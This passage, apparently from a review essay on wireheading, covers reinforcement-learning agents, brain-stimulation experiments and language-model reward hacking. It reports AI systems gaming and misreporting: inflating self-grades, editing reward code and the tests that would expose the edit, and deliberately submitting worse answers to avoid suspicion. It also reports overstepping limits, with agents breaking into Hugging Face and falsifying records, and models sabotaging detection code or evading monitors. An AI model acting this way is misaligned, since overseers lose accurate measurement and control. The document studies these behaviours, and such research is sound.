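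$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t=D(h_0)-D(h_T)\le 0.75.$$

The agent can't collect more relief than the drive it started with. If it lets a need grow in order to relieve it again, it loses as much reward from the growth as it gains from the relief. Metoyer proves that the limit of 0.75 also holds with discounting.

One of the agent's seven actions, "done", normally does nothing, but in the tampering runs it set all three needs to zero. Using it once on the first step therefore earned the whole 0.75. After that, using it could only recover the reward the agent had just lost as the needs grew.

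An agent earns the most reward by pressing the button once or twice and then doing the task. If it never finishes the task, it can get a total reward of at most 0.75. Metoyer found the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts per task and replayed it with one or two button presses added. The best version earned at least 1.46 on every layout, after discounting.

The agents didn't learn to do that. Metoyer trained them with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, for 2 million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near its end. Some runs used normalisation, which rescales each small batch of training data to keep the learning signal about the same size.

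| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset button | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across all DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In the setting of the first row, agents trained on the task reward alone, with no needs, solved it in 11 of 20 runs. The extra reward helped a great deal when the agent could not satisfy it directly, but when it could, the agent did worse than with the task reward alone.

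### What the agents learned instead

At the end of training, these agents still chose among the seven actions almost at random. With slowly growing needs, they pressed the button on 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance. With fast-growing needs, they pressed it on 19% to 27%. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in most episodes, opened the door in about one in six, and wandered until time was nearly up. Their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected 93% to 96% of the possible 0.75. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task, rather than that it learned to tamper.

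Metoyer offers an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode. This alone keeps its needs near zero, so it can gain little more except by timing its presses better. Each press also brings relief immediately, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare. In a normalised batch, the many small amounts of relief may set the scale and outweigh the occasional success. Normalisation can't be the full explanation, because the agents also failed without it. But agents with no extra reward failed without it too, so that comparison doesn't show much.

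In the training logs, 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs reached the goal at least once, and the first time was typically after about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had made real progress before losing it. Turner and Byrnes describe an exploit that an agent doesn't learn because it never encounters it. In the failed runs here, the agents reached the goal by accident and still didn't learn to reach it reliably, so a single exposure to something rewarding doesn't always make an agent keep seeking it.

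A price on the button fixed the problem. Metoyer subtracted a fixed cost for each press, in the setting of the first row of the table:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the grid, tampering stops being worthwhile for the best policy once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011, so the agents recovered at some penalty above that. For an agent that presses at random, a penalty of 0.1 per press adds up to about 9 per episode, twelve times the most reward it could get by meeting its needs. Random behavior is then no longer comfortable, which fits Metoyer's explanation. The agents still learned more slowly than they did without a button.

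Agents could also do poorly without tampering. When needs grew quickly, many DoorKey agents without the button spent whole episodes dropping the key and picking it up again. With normalisation, none did this at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Repeatedly picking up the key relieved the need to grasp, while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. In the runs with the fastest growth, these agents' needs gave them a total of about −1.3 to −1.5, far below what they would have earned by solving the task.

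### Predictions that failed

Metoyer fixed predictions in advance for each of the last four rounds of experiments, and before each of the last three also recorded a digital fingerprint of the predictions file. Of 23 hypotheses, 9 failed.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula combining growth, discounting and size of bonus predicts who keeps picking up the key | A change that should have nearly stopped it left 7 of 10 agents doing it, as before |
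| Agents don't farm a bonus that pays only once | The scoring rule labelled all 10 as farmers, but replays showed them just dragging out episodes |
| Farming sets in because agents haven't found the goal yet | Starting agents in the goal room left 10 of 20 farming, against 9 of 20 |
| Larger bonuses cause more farming, unless normalisation removes the effect | Without normalisation, nobody farmed at any size |
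| Needs that keep growing speed up learning | Agents with needs that didn't grow learned about as fast |
| Normalisation makes repeated pressing more common | Every agent with a button pressed repeatedly, with or without it |
| At a cost of 0.1, agents keep pressing and fail | Metoyer expected 3 of 20 to succeed, and all 20 did |
| Farming also appears in KeyCorridor | It appeared early in training but didn't last |
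| At least a fifth of the agents that found the goal and lost it had partly learned it first | 7 of 77 had |

Several of these failures concern the mechanism, so the explanation is less certain than the solve counts. A difference of 0 against 20 out of 20 would almost never arise by chance, and it appeared in both tasks. The agents' narrow view of the grid can't explain the difference either, because agents without the button had the same view.

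It is less clear how far the result extends. Metoyer, the preprint's only author, tested one algorithm in two small gridworlds, with nearly identical settings throughout. Metoyer didn't vary PPO's small bonus for random behaviour, although the failed agents ended up acting almost completely at random. With a different bonus, they might succeed. The button was also always within reach, unlike most real reward processes. Metoyer calculated what a solution would earn after the experiments, and readers have to take the author's word for when the fingerprints were made. However, the code and data are public and all the training ran on one desktop computer, so somebody else could check the result cheaply.

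### The Snake agents of 2018

The idea that a learner might get stuck on a reward that does it no good is older. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) looked for this behaviour in the computer game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself.

They started from a 2004 model of addiction by A. David Redish. In ordinary learning, an agent raises its estimate of a state's value when the outcome is better than expected, and stops when the estimate is right. Redish supposed that a drug produces a surge of dopamine that registers as "better than expected" no matter how high the estimate already is, so the estimate keeps rising with every dose.

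The Snake game offered two foods. A seed brought a reward of 20 and made the snake one unit longer. A "drug" brought $k$ times that reward and made the snake $u$ units longer, so it paid more now and made the rest of the game harder. On a board of 64 squares, with a snake that starts at length 4 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the authors derived two conditions for addiction:

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma}>64-4=60,\qquad \frac{k}{u}<1.$$

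One group of agents trained with a drug that did nothing, a second with $k=1.5$ and $u=4$, and a third with $k=6$ and $u=8$. The agents with an active drug scored clearly lower than the first group and ate slightly more drugs than seeds.

That is weak evidence of addiction. The preference for drugs wasn't statistically significant, and Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have got stuck in a mediocre policy. The lower scores partly reflect a harder game, since a snake that ran into an active drug by accident grew by four or eight units. Behzadan and colleagues also present the last group as meeting both conditions, but $(6-1)/0.9$ is about 5.6, far below 60. To meet the first condition, $k$ would have to exceed 55, and under the second a single drug would then nearly fill the board. The game also lacked Redish's mechanism, because the drug was an ordinary reward whose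 value an agent could learn correctly. Like Metoyer's, the experiment does show learners settling for less than the reward available.

### Whether a bounded reward is safe

Some researchers hope to make agents safer by limiting how much reward they can get. Metoyer cites Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö as arguing that bounded goals, like a thermostat's, give an agent less reason to go to extremes.

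The effect of a bound on reward depends on whether it applies to each step or to the whole episode. The dominance lemma of Africa and Ting bounds only the reward per step, so an agent still does best by tampering and collecting the maximum forever. Metoyer's limit applies to the whole episode, so the button gives almost no further reward after the first press. A good planner then has no reason to stay there and may as well finish the task. This kind of bound removes the incentive to abandon the task, provided that finishing it adds enough reward.

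The limit on the total made the button nearly worthless after the first press, but this didn't protect the agents in training, because almost any behavior that included some pressing already earned close to the maximum. An unlimited reward doesn't solve the problem either. When Metoyer gave a fixed bonus for every pick-up, with no limit and no normalisation, all 20 agents repeatedly collected it, making nearly 300 pick-ups per episode.

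The penalty for pressing worked better than the bound alone, but Metoyer knew exactly which action was the exploit and could penalize every use of it. In REALab, where the penalty depended on a detector, an agent learned to evade the detector.

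## Language models that control or game their own scores

Metoyer's agents had to press the reset button to learn what it did. A language model that grades its own work can get reward more directly, by giving itself a high grade. Developers already rely on such grades, for example when a model criticises its own answers to produce training data.

Language models have raised their scores in several ways, from setting the reward directly to finding answers in places they weren't supposed to look. Only some of these cases are wireheading. A model may have changed the measurement, exploited a poor measure, or aimed to pass for some other reason, and the score alone seldom shows which.

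### A model that writes its own grade

Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news article in one sentence. ROUGE, a measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, supplied the true score for the last task. Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

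- In *Control*, the model only answers, and its reward is the true score.
- In *Honest*, the model also gives its answer a grade between 0 and 1, but its reward is still the true score.
- In *Selfgrade*, the model's own grade is its reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right.

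Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of using the grade as the reward. Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. Decoupling the grade from the reward therefore reduced inflation by about 0.37, but more than half remained. On the other two tasks, the Honest models showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too low.

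Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from how ROUGE measures quality, since it gives a low score to a good summary that is worded differently from the reference. If a model rates a decent summary at 0.75 and its ROUGE score is 0.20, the model counts as overconfident by 0.55.

Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation, since inflation in Selfgrade was only about 0.20 for film reviews. But a grade can't exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that gets 80% of the reviews right can inflate its grades by at most 0.20.

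This is as close to literal wireheading as any experiment with language models has come, since the model sets the reward signal and the signal stops tracking the work. It is also an easy case, because the experimenters had already connected the grade to the reward, so the models didn't have to seize anything, and every answer gave them another chance to try a high grade. The result agrees with the dominance lemma, but ordinary reinforcement is enough to produce it, because a higher grade always brought a higher reward. If a model raised its grades as soon as it learned what they were for, before training had rewarded it for doing so, that would be evidence that it understood the connection.

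Africa and Ting warn that the remedy may not work for more capable models. A model with information that people read its grades could inflate them to influence whether people trust or deploy it, even if the grades have no effect on its reward. Their experiment couldn't detect this, and they don't claim that results from two small models apply to the largest ones.

### Rewriting the code that computes the reward

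In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns minor forms of gaming goes on to tamper with its reward. Their study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattery of a user's political views. In a later task, the model could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. Finally, the researchers gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit a file that appeared to compute its reward.

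The model edited the file to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. When the researchers retrained the first model not to game the earlier tasks, it tampered less often but didn't stop altogether.

Editing the reward function is wireheading under even the narrowest definition. But *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that the files played no part in the actual training, so the edits didn't increase the model's reward. The experiment shows that a tendency to game one task can spread to tampering in another, but not how a model behaves once tampering does increase its reward.

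*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a set-up in which language models could increase their reward during reinforcement learning by editing the tests that scored their code. Nobody told the models to cheat, but they learned to replace the tests with ones that always passed. The researchers gave them this access to study how hacking develops. They don't present the set-up as typical of real training systems, where a developer could deny the model permission to edit the tests.

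A model can also distort its reward process without aiming at reward. *Alignment Tampering* is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which preferences between a model's answers determine what training reinforces. A model can exploit this process so that training strengthens some unwanted behavior, such as promoting a brand or a political message. This can happen even if the model doesn't know it is in training. So proof that a model corrupted its own feedback wouldn't establish that it was seeking a higher reward.

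### What a model learns along with the hack

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers taught a model about possible hacks, then trained it on coding tasks, used in Anthropic's own training, that they knew were vulnerable to such hacks. The model learned to make the tests report success without solving the problems.

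Around the same time, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

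Three remedies helped: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which meant telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable there. With inoculation prompting, the model hacked almost all the time, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that a model ordinarily learns to associate hacking with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks the association. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which inoculation still led to undesirable behavior in other settings.

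The effect of the prompt is relevant to Turner's dispute with people who expect training to produce reward-seekers. The model exploited the same tests with and without permission, but training changed it differently depending on what the prompt said. We couldn't have predicted this difference from the rewarded actions alone. The experiment doesn't show how often such hacking arises by itself, because the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the vulnerable tasks.

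### The July agents and a check that didn't exist

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark scored them.

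Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, the flag can't be retrieved through that flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

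Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had concluded from the benchmark's published description that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags for full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify their records or interfere with the scoring, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

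METR had an AI model classify the motives that 100 agents expressed as they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could express several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

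About 60 agents seemed to be primarily after the scorer, and about 30 after solutions or earlier records. METR didn't check the classifications in detail. It also notes that an agent might have wanted old records to learn about the scorer, so the two motives are hard to separate.

These agents tried to change the measuring process, although nobody had designed the test to invite this. They resemble the agent in Cohen's argument, which forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and tests them. Some arranged for information about the scorer to reach other agents after their own runs had ended. METR saw no general method of deceiving the scorer succeed during the period it studied. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified outputs, but all those METR found were small trials of the technique.

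It is less clear that each agent was trying to maximise its own score. To get results that would help the others, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like many of the volunteers, it believed the imaginary check had already disqualified it, so it didn't think it was giving up much. Another agent, which had proposed one of these experiments, cancelled its own part just before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too great. If an agent gave up a pass it still expected to get, that would be a clearer sign of concern for the group. Training may also partly explain why the agents helped each other, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that they had learned to collaborate in some settings.

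METR's conclusions depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that read most of the transcripts for the investigators. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of this model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the agents' motives.

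### Cheating that leaves the scorer alone

METR (2026) had already run into the problem in June, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. METR usually measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, based on how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

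METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to learn about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate of the model's ability depended on how METR treated those attempts.

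| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures could underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do the tasks without cheating.

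The examples METR gives are reward hacking without tampering, because the model learned about the answer but did not change the scorer. Similarly, a student who has seen the answer key gets the correct mark for her paper, but the mark no longer measures what she knows. METR thinks that its own prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often the model cheats, so the cheating rate does not measure a fixed trait of the model.

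A benchmark called ImpossibleBench makes cheating easier to identify. As *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) explains, it gives coding agents tests that contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass all the tests only by breaking a rule. A perfect score is then evidence of cheating but not of the motive, since an agent might break the rule to get the score or because it thought the tests reflected what the user really wanted.

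A model's score can exceed its real performance even if the model hasn't discovered how to game the score. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of some small gridworlds from 2017. The models saw the grid and a list of possible actions, but not the goal. In the garden with a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, GPT-5-mini got an observed reward of 13.26 and a true reward of 3.41, which is consistent with exploiting the bucket. But the highest possible observed reward was about 55, so if the model discovered the trick, it used it poorly.

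In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over the same reward tile instead of going round the course. It earned an observed reward of only 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.07 by completing laps as intended. Much like Metoyer's agents, GPT-5-mini had settled into a loop that did badly on both the intended task and the observed reward, even though its behavior looks like a standard case of gaming a poor measure.

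Good behavior could be misleading too. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well in a test of whether agents resist being switched off, but only because it mistook the tile that interrupts it for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and concluded that it had picked the object up.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the reward. Training raised the observed reward without improving the true one. The models were competent enough to find a fairly rewarding strategy straight away, and they settled on it without discovering a better one. Larger models and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem.

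### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards the behavior that developers intend, a model that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intent. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers intend. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

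They make two copies of a model. They train one on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses the grader's supposed favourite, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy uses that same style when the grader is supposed to dislike it, the measure is

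$$R_1-R_2.$$

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader, and a negative one means that it follows the leadership.

The documents have to mention both the grader and the users. In early trials where they described only one, models guessed that the other would agree, so a model could adopt the grader's style because it believed users wanted it too. Stating the preferences in the prompt is no better, because a capable model may recognise a test. When researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

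To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whether that party was the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership.

They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest but can finish the job only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

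Gaps in percentages can be hard to compare when one rate is near 0% or 100%, so for coding style Højmark and colleagues compare the log odds of each rate $R$, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. On that scale, the gap in broken promises would be about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one, so the increase isn't an artifact of using percentages.

Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to hack. This supports the concern behind the Anthropic study that learning to hack affects a model's behavior beyond the hacked tasks.

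The method gives better evidence of motive than a model's stated reasoning does. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. They also cite a Claude Mythos model whose score alone would not have revealed its cheating. It got hold of the correct answers but deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

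But a model that follows its grader may not value reward for itself. It might please the grader so that training leaves its other goals alone, and the test would give the same result. The two kinds of model should behave differently when the grader can no longer affect anything else they care about, since only the model that values reward for itself would still have a reason to please it. The o3 results also come from a narrow set of tasks and from versions that OpenAI hadn't finished training, so they don't show how often a released model behaves this way.

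### Fewer detected hacks

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that when cheating was penalized during training, models stopped using the hacks that a monitor could detect but still learned the others. The tampering detector in REALab had the same problem. The paper proposes a method called GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged, so the model has no penalty to avoid by getting past the monitor. GRAFT instead uses the monitor's warnings to control how the network learns, with the aim of confining the unwanted behavior to a part of the network that researchers can remove.

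According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, OpenAI built a test modelled on the July incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, and that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none.

This could mean that Astra is less inclined to cheat, or that it recognizes this kind of test. In June, before either the attack or the new model, METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since a developer that notices obvious misbehavior has a better chance of noticing something worse. A low score would be more convincing if it held up when researchers changed what the model believed its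 graders wanted.

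## What direct stimulation of the brain does to animals and people

People who fear wireheading themselves usually imagine a pleasure so strong that anyone who tried it would neglect everything else, as Niven's addict did. In real experiments, laboratory rats pressed a lever for electric current. People with this fear often say the rats kept pressing until they starved, but they leave out how the rats got their food and assume that an animal that keeps pressing must be enjoying itself.

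### Rats at the pedal

James Olds and Peter Milner found the effect by accident. In an account reproduced by HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds recalled that they had planned to study a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds put a rat in an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that it kept going back to wherever it had received the last burst.

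In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner then let rats deliver the current themselves. The rats kept pressing a lever when the only reward was a brief pulse to the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain. They pressed about as often as rats do for natural rewards, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*.

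The much higher rates in popular accounts come from other parts of the brain. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described a box with a pedal that switched on a weak current for at most half a second. To get more, the rat had to release the pedal and press again. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because they stepped on the pedal when looking out of the box's only opening, and about five times an hour after that. With current, the rate depended on where the electrode was.

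| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |

An early experiment on rats used 76 electrodes, meant as a rough random sample of sites in the midbrain and forebrain. Of these, 36 made the rats seek more current, 11 made them avoid it, and 29 did neither.

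To test whether the rats sought the current or had just developed a compulsion in a small box, Olds made them run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day averaged over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. The rats hadn't yet had any current on those mornings, so they must have been running towards something they remembered.

Olds also tested how much pain the rats would accept. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for this than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as the hunger.

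The current seemed to act on different systems at different sites, not on a single pleasure centre. Rats pressed more at some sites when they were hungry, and at others when they had more testosterone. One castrated rat pressed for 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high, but ignored even 55 microamperes when its testosterone was low. In a group of 16 rats, testosterone tended to lower the rate of pressing at the sites where hunger raised it, and vice versa. Olds concluded that the electrodes were reaching the systems that ordinarily make food and sex rewarding.

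### Whether the rats starved

In a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, rats could get food only during a limited session each day, and the lever for brain stimulation worked during the same session. A rat that spent the session stimulating itself couldn't eat later that day, and some rats starved themselves under these conditions. *Wireheading* (Taylor, 2012), a student essay, cites the experiment for the usual, more general claim that rats able to stimulate their own reward centre will press the lever until they die of hunger.

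In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) ran a similar test on 16 rats, first with water and then with food. In the food test, each rat got all its food by pressing a lever for small pellets during one 30-minute session a day. Once its weight was stable, the researchers switched on a second lever on the opposite wall, which delivered brain stimulation. For four days, the rat had half an hour a day to divide between the two levers.

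Eight rats almost completely neglected the food, and the same eight had neglected the water. The other eight kept pressing for both at a steady rate and continued to eat and drink, even with a time limit that seems designed to produce starvation.

The rats missed their meals because getting the current took up the time they had for eating, not because the current took away their appetite. Rossi and Stutz tested this by recording when each rat had stimulated itself, and later delivering the same pattern of current while only the food lever worked. The rats pressed for food at least as often as they had without the current.

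The electrode's position largely determined which rats did this. Seven of the eight that neglected food had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. The eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area, where the fibres come together. None of the rats that kept eating had an electrode in the bundle. The rats that neglected food had also pressed faster for stimulation before they had to choose. Rossi and Stutz think the rats chose the current simply because it was a stronger reward than food or water, though they acknowledge they couldn't separate the effect of the reward's strength from that of the electrode's location.

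Brief daily feeding is risky for a rat even without an electrode. Epling and Pierce (1984) discuss experiments on rats that had a running wheel and a short daily feeding period, 30 minutes in one of them. Resting rats on that schedule settled at a stable weight, but the runners did not. Boakes, whose research uses one hour of food a day, also calls the runners' progressive weight loss "self starvation". In most of these experiments the wheel was closed at mealtimes, so the rats didn't have to choose between running and food, unlike Rossi and Stutz's rats, which had to choose between current and food. But the results show that running can be enough to make a rat on this schedule waste away.

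A rat can survive for a long time with constant access to brain stimulation. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) let a single rat stimulate itself day and night for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, about 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. It must have taken breaks to drink, since a rat can't live for 20 days without water.

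Animals also do not always prefer stimulation to food. When experimenters offered rats a choice between brain stimulation and sugar pellets, the rats either preferred the sugar or had no clear preference, depending on the frequency of the current and the amount of sugar.

*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) goes further and claims to refute the idea that the rewarding effect of this stimulation overrides the need to eat. The rats in this study received continuous current in the medial forebrain bundle for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose while the current was still on. But these rats didn't have to press for the current, so they never had to choose between it and food. The experiment supports Rossi and Stutz's finding that the current itself doesn't abolish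 appetite, but it doesn't refute the finding that some rats will give up meals to get it.

### Patients with electrodes

Doctors had put current into a human brain long before Olds experimented on rats. In Unseen Histories' *An Unnatural History of Technology in the Brain with Mike Jay* (2026), Jay, who wrote a cultural history called *Wireheads*, describes a case from Ohio in 1874. Mary Rafferty, an Irish servant, had an ulcer that had eaten through her skull. A doctor persuaded her to let him probe her brain with an electrified needle, and he continued until she had a seizure. She fell into a coma and later died. The medical press called the experiment an appalling breach of ethics that nobody should repeat.

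Robert Heath, of Tulane University, put electrodes into the brains of 26 severely mentally ill patients between 1950 and 1952, before Olds and Milner published. Taylor describes some of the results. When Heath stimulated the septal area of a severely depressed woman, she told him he must be hitting "some goody place". Stimulation there also relieved pain in people with cancer and arthritis, and stopped some patients' violent episodes for long periods. One depressed man with a device for stimulating himself used it 1,500 times an hour until the researchers took it away.

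Taylor took these stories from a popular book, *The Three-Pound Universe*, in which Heath describes his own work. Several patients reported pleasure or relief, which is evidence that septal stimulation can feel good. The stories are much weaker evidence of how often it does, or of how the patients who said nothing memorable responded.

Some of this work was also plainly abusive. Heath operated on the brains of severely ill people who depended on his hospital for care, which made it hard for them to refuse. In 1972 Charles Moan and Heath published an experiment in which they used septal stimulation to try to make a gay man, whom they called B-19, heterosexual. As part of the procedure, they arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute. His sexuality was not an illness and did not justify putting electrodes in his brain.

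B-19 is nevertheless one of the most cited cases of human wireheading. He said the stimulation made him feel pleasure, alertness and warmth. When the researchers took the device away, he protested and begged to press it a few more times.

In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described the case that most resembles the rats at the lever. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she discovered that it could also give her pleasure. At home, where she controlled the device herself, she came to spend entire days on stimulation and neglected her family and hygiene. By the time her family intervened, she had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

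Unlike the rats, she had no half-hour limit on meals that could explain what she neglected. Her case therefore shows that a person can stimulate herself compulsively even when she has other things to do. But it is a single case, and Taylor notes that the woman had a history of addiction, so we can't infer from it how likely the same thing would be in somebody else with the same electrode.

Taylor is more optimistic about most people. She relies on Heath's remark that people don't stimulate themselves constantly as long as they feel good, and that the current has a big effect only when they are depressed. But this is the impression of one researcher who worked with psychiatric patients, and even on a good day they may respond differently from people who have never been ill.

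Later patients have mostly received *deep brain stimulation*, in which doctors implant electrodes and choose the settings to treat a disease. Taylor cites a 2006 newspaper report about patients with depression who said their heaviness and emptiness disappeared as soon as the current came on. These patients were getting relief from an illness rather than a burst of pleasure for each press.

Stimulating a reward region can even reduce compulsive behavior. *Aberrant impulse control circuitry in obesity* (2022) describes a woman who often lost control of her eating. Doctors put electrodes in her nucleus accumbens, which receives dopamine signals from the ventral tegmental area. The device switched on automatically when it detected a particular pattern of brain activity. Within a day she reported more control over what she ate. After 12 weeks, her episodes of uncontrolled eating had fallen from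 an average of 12 a week to 5.

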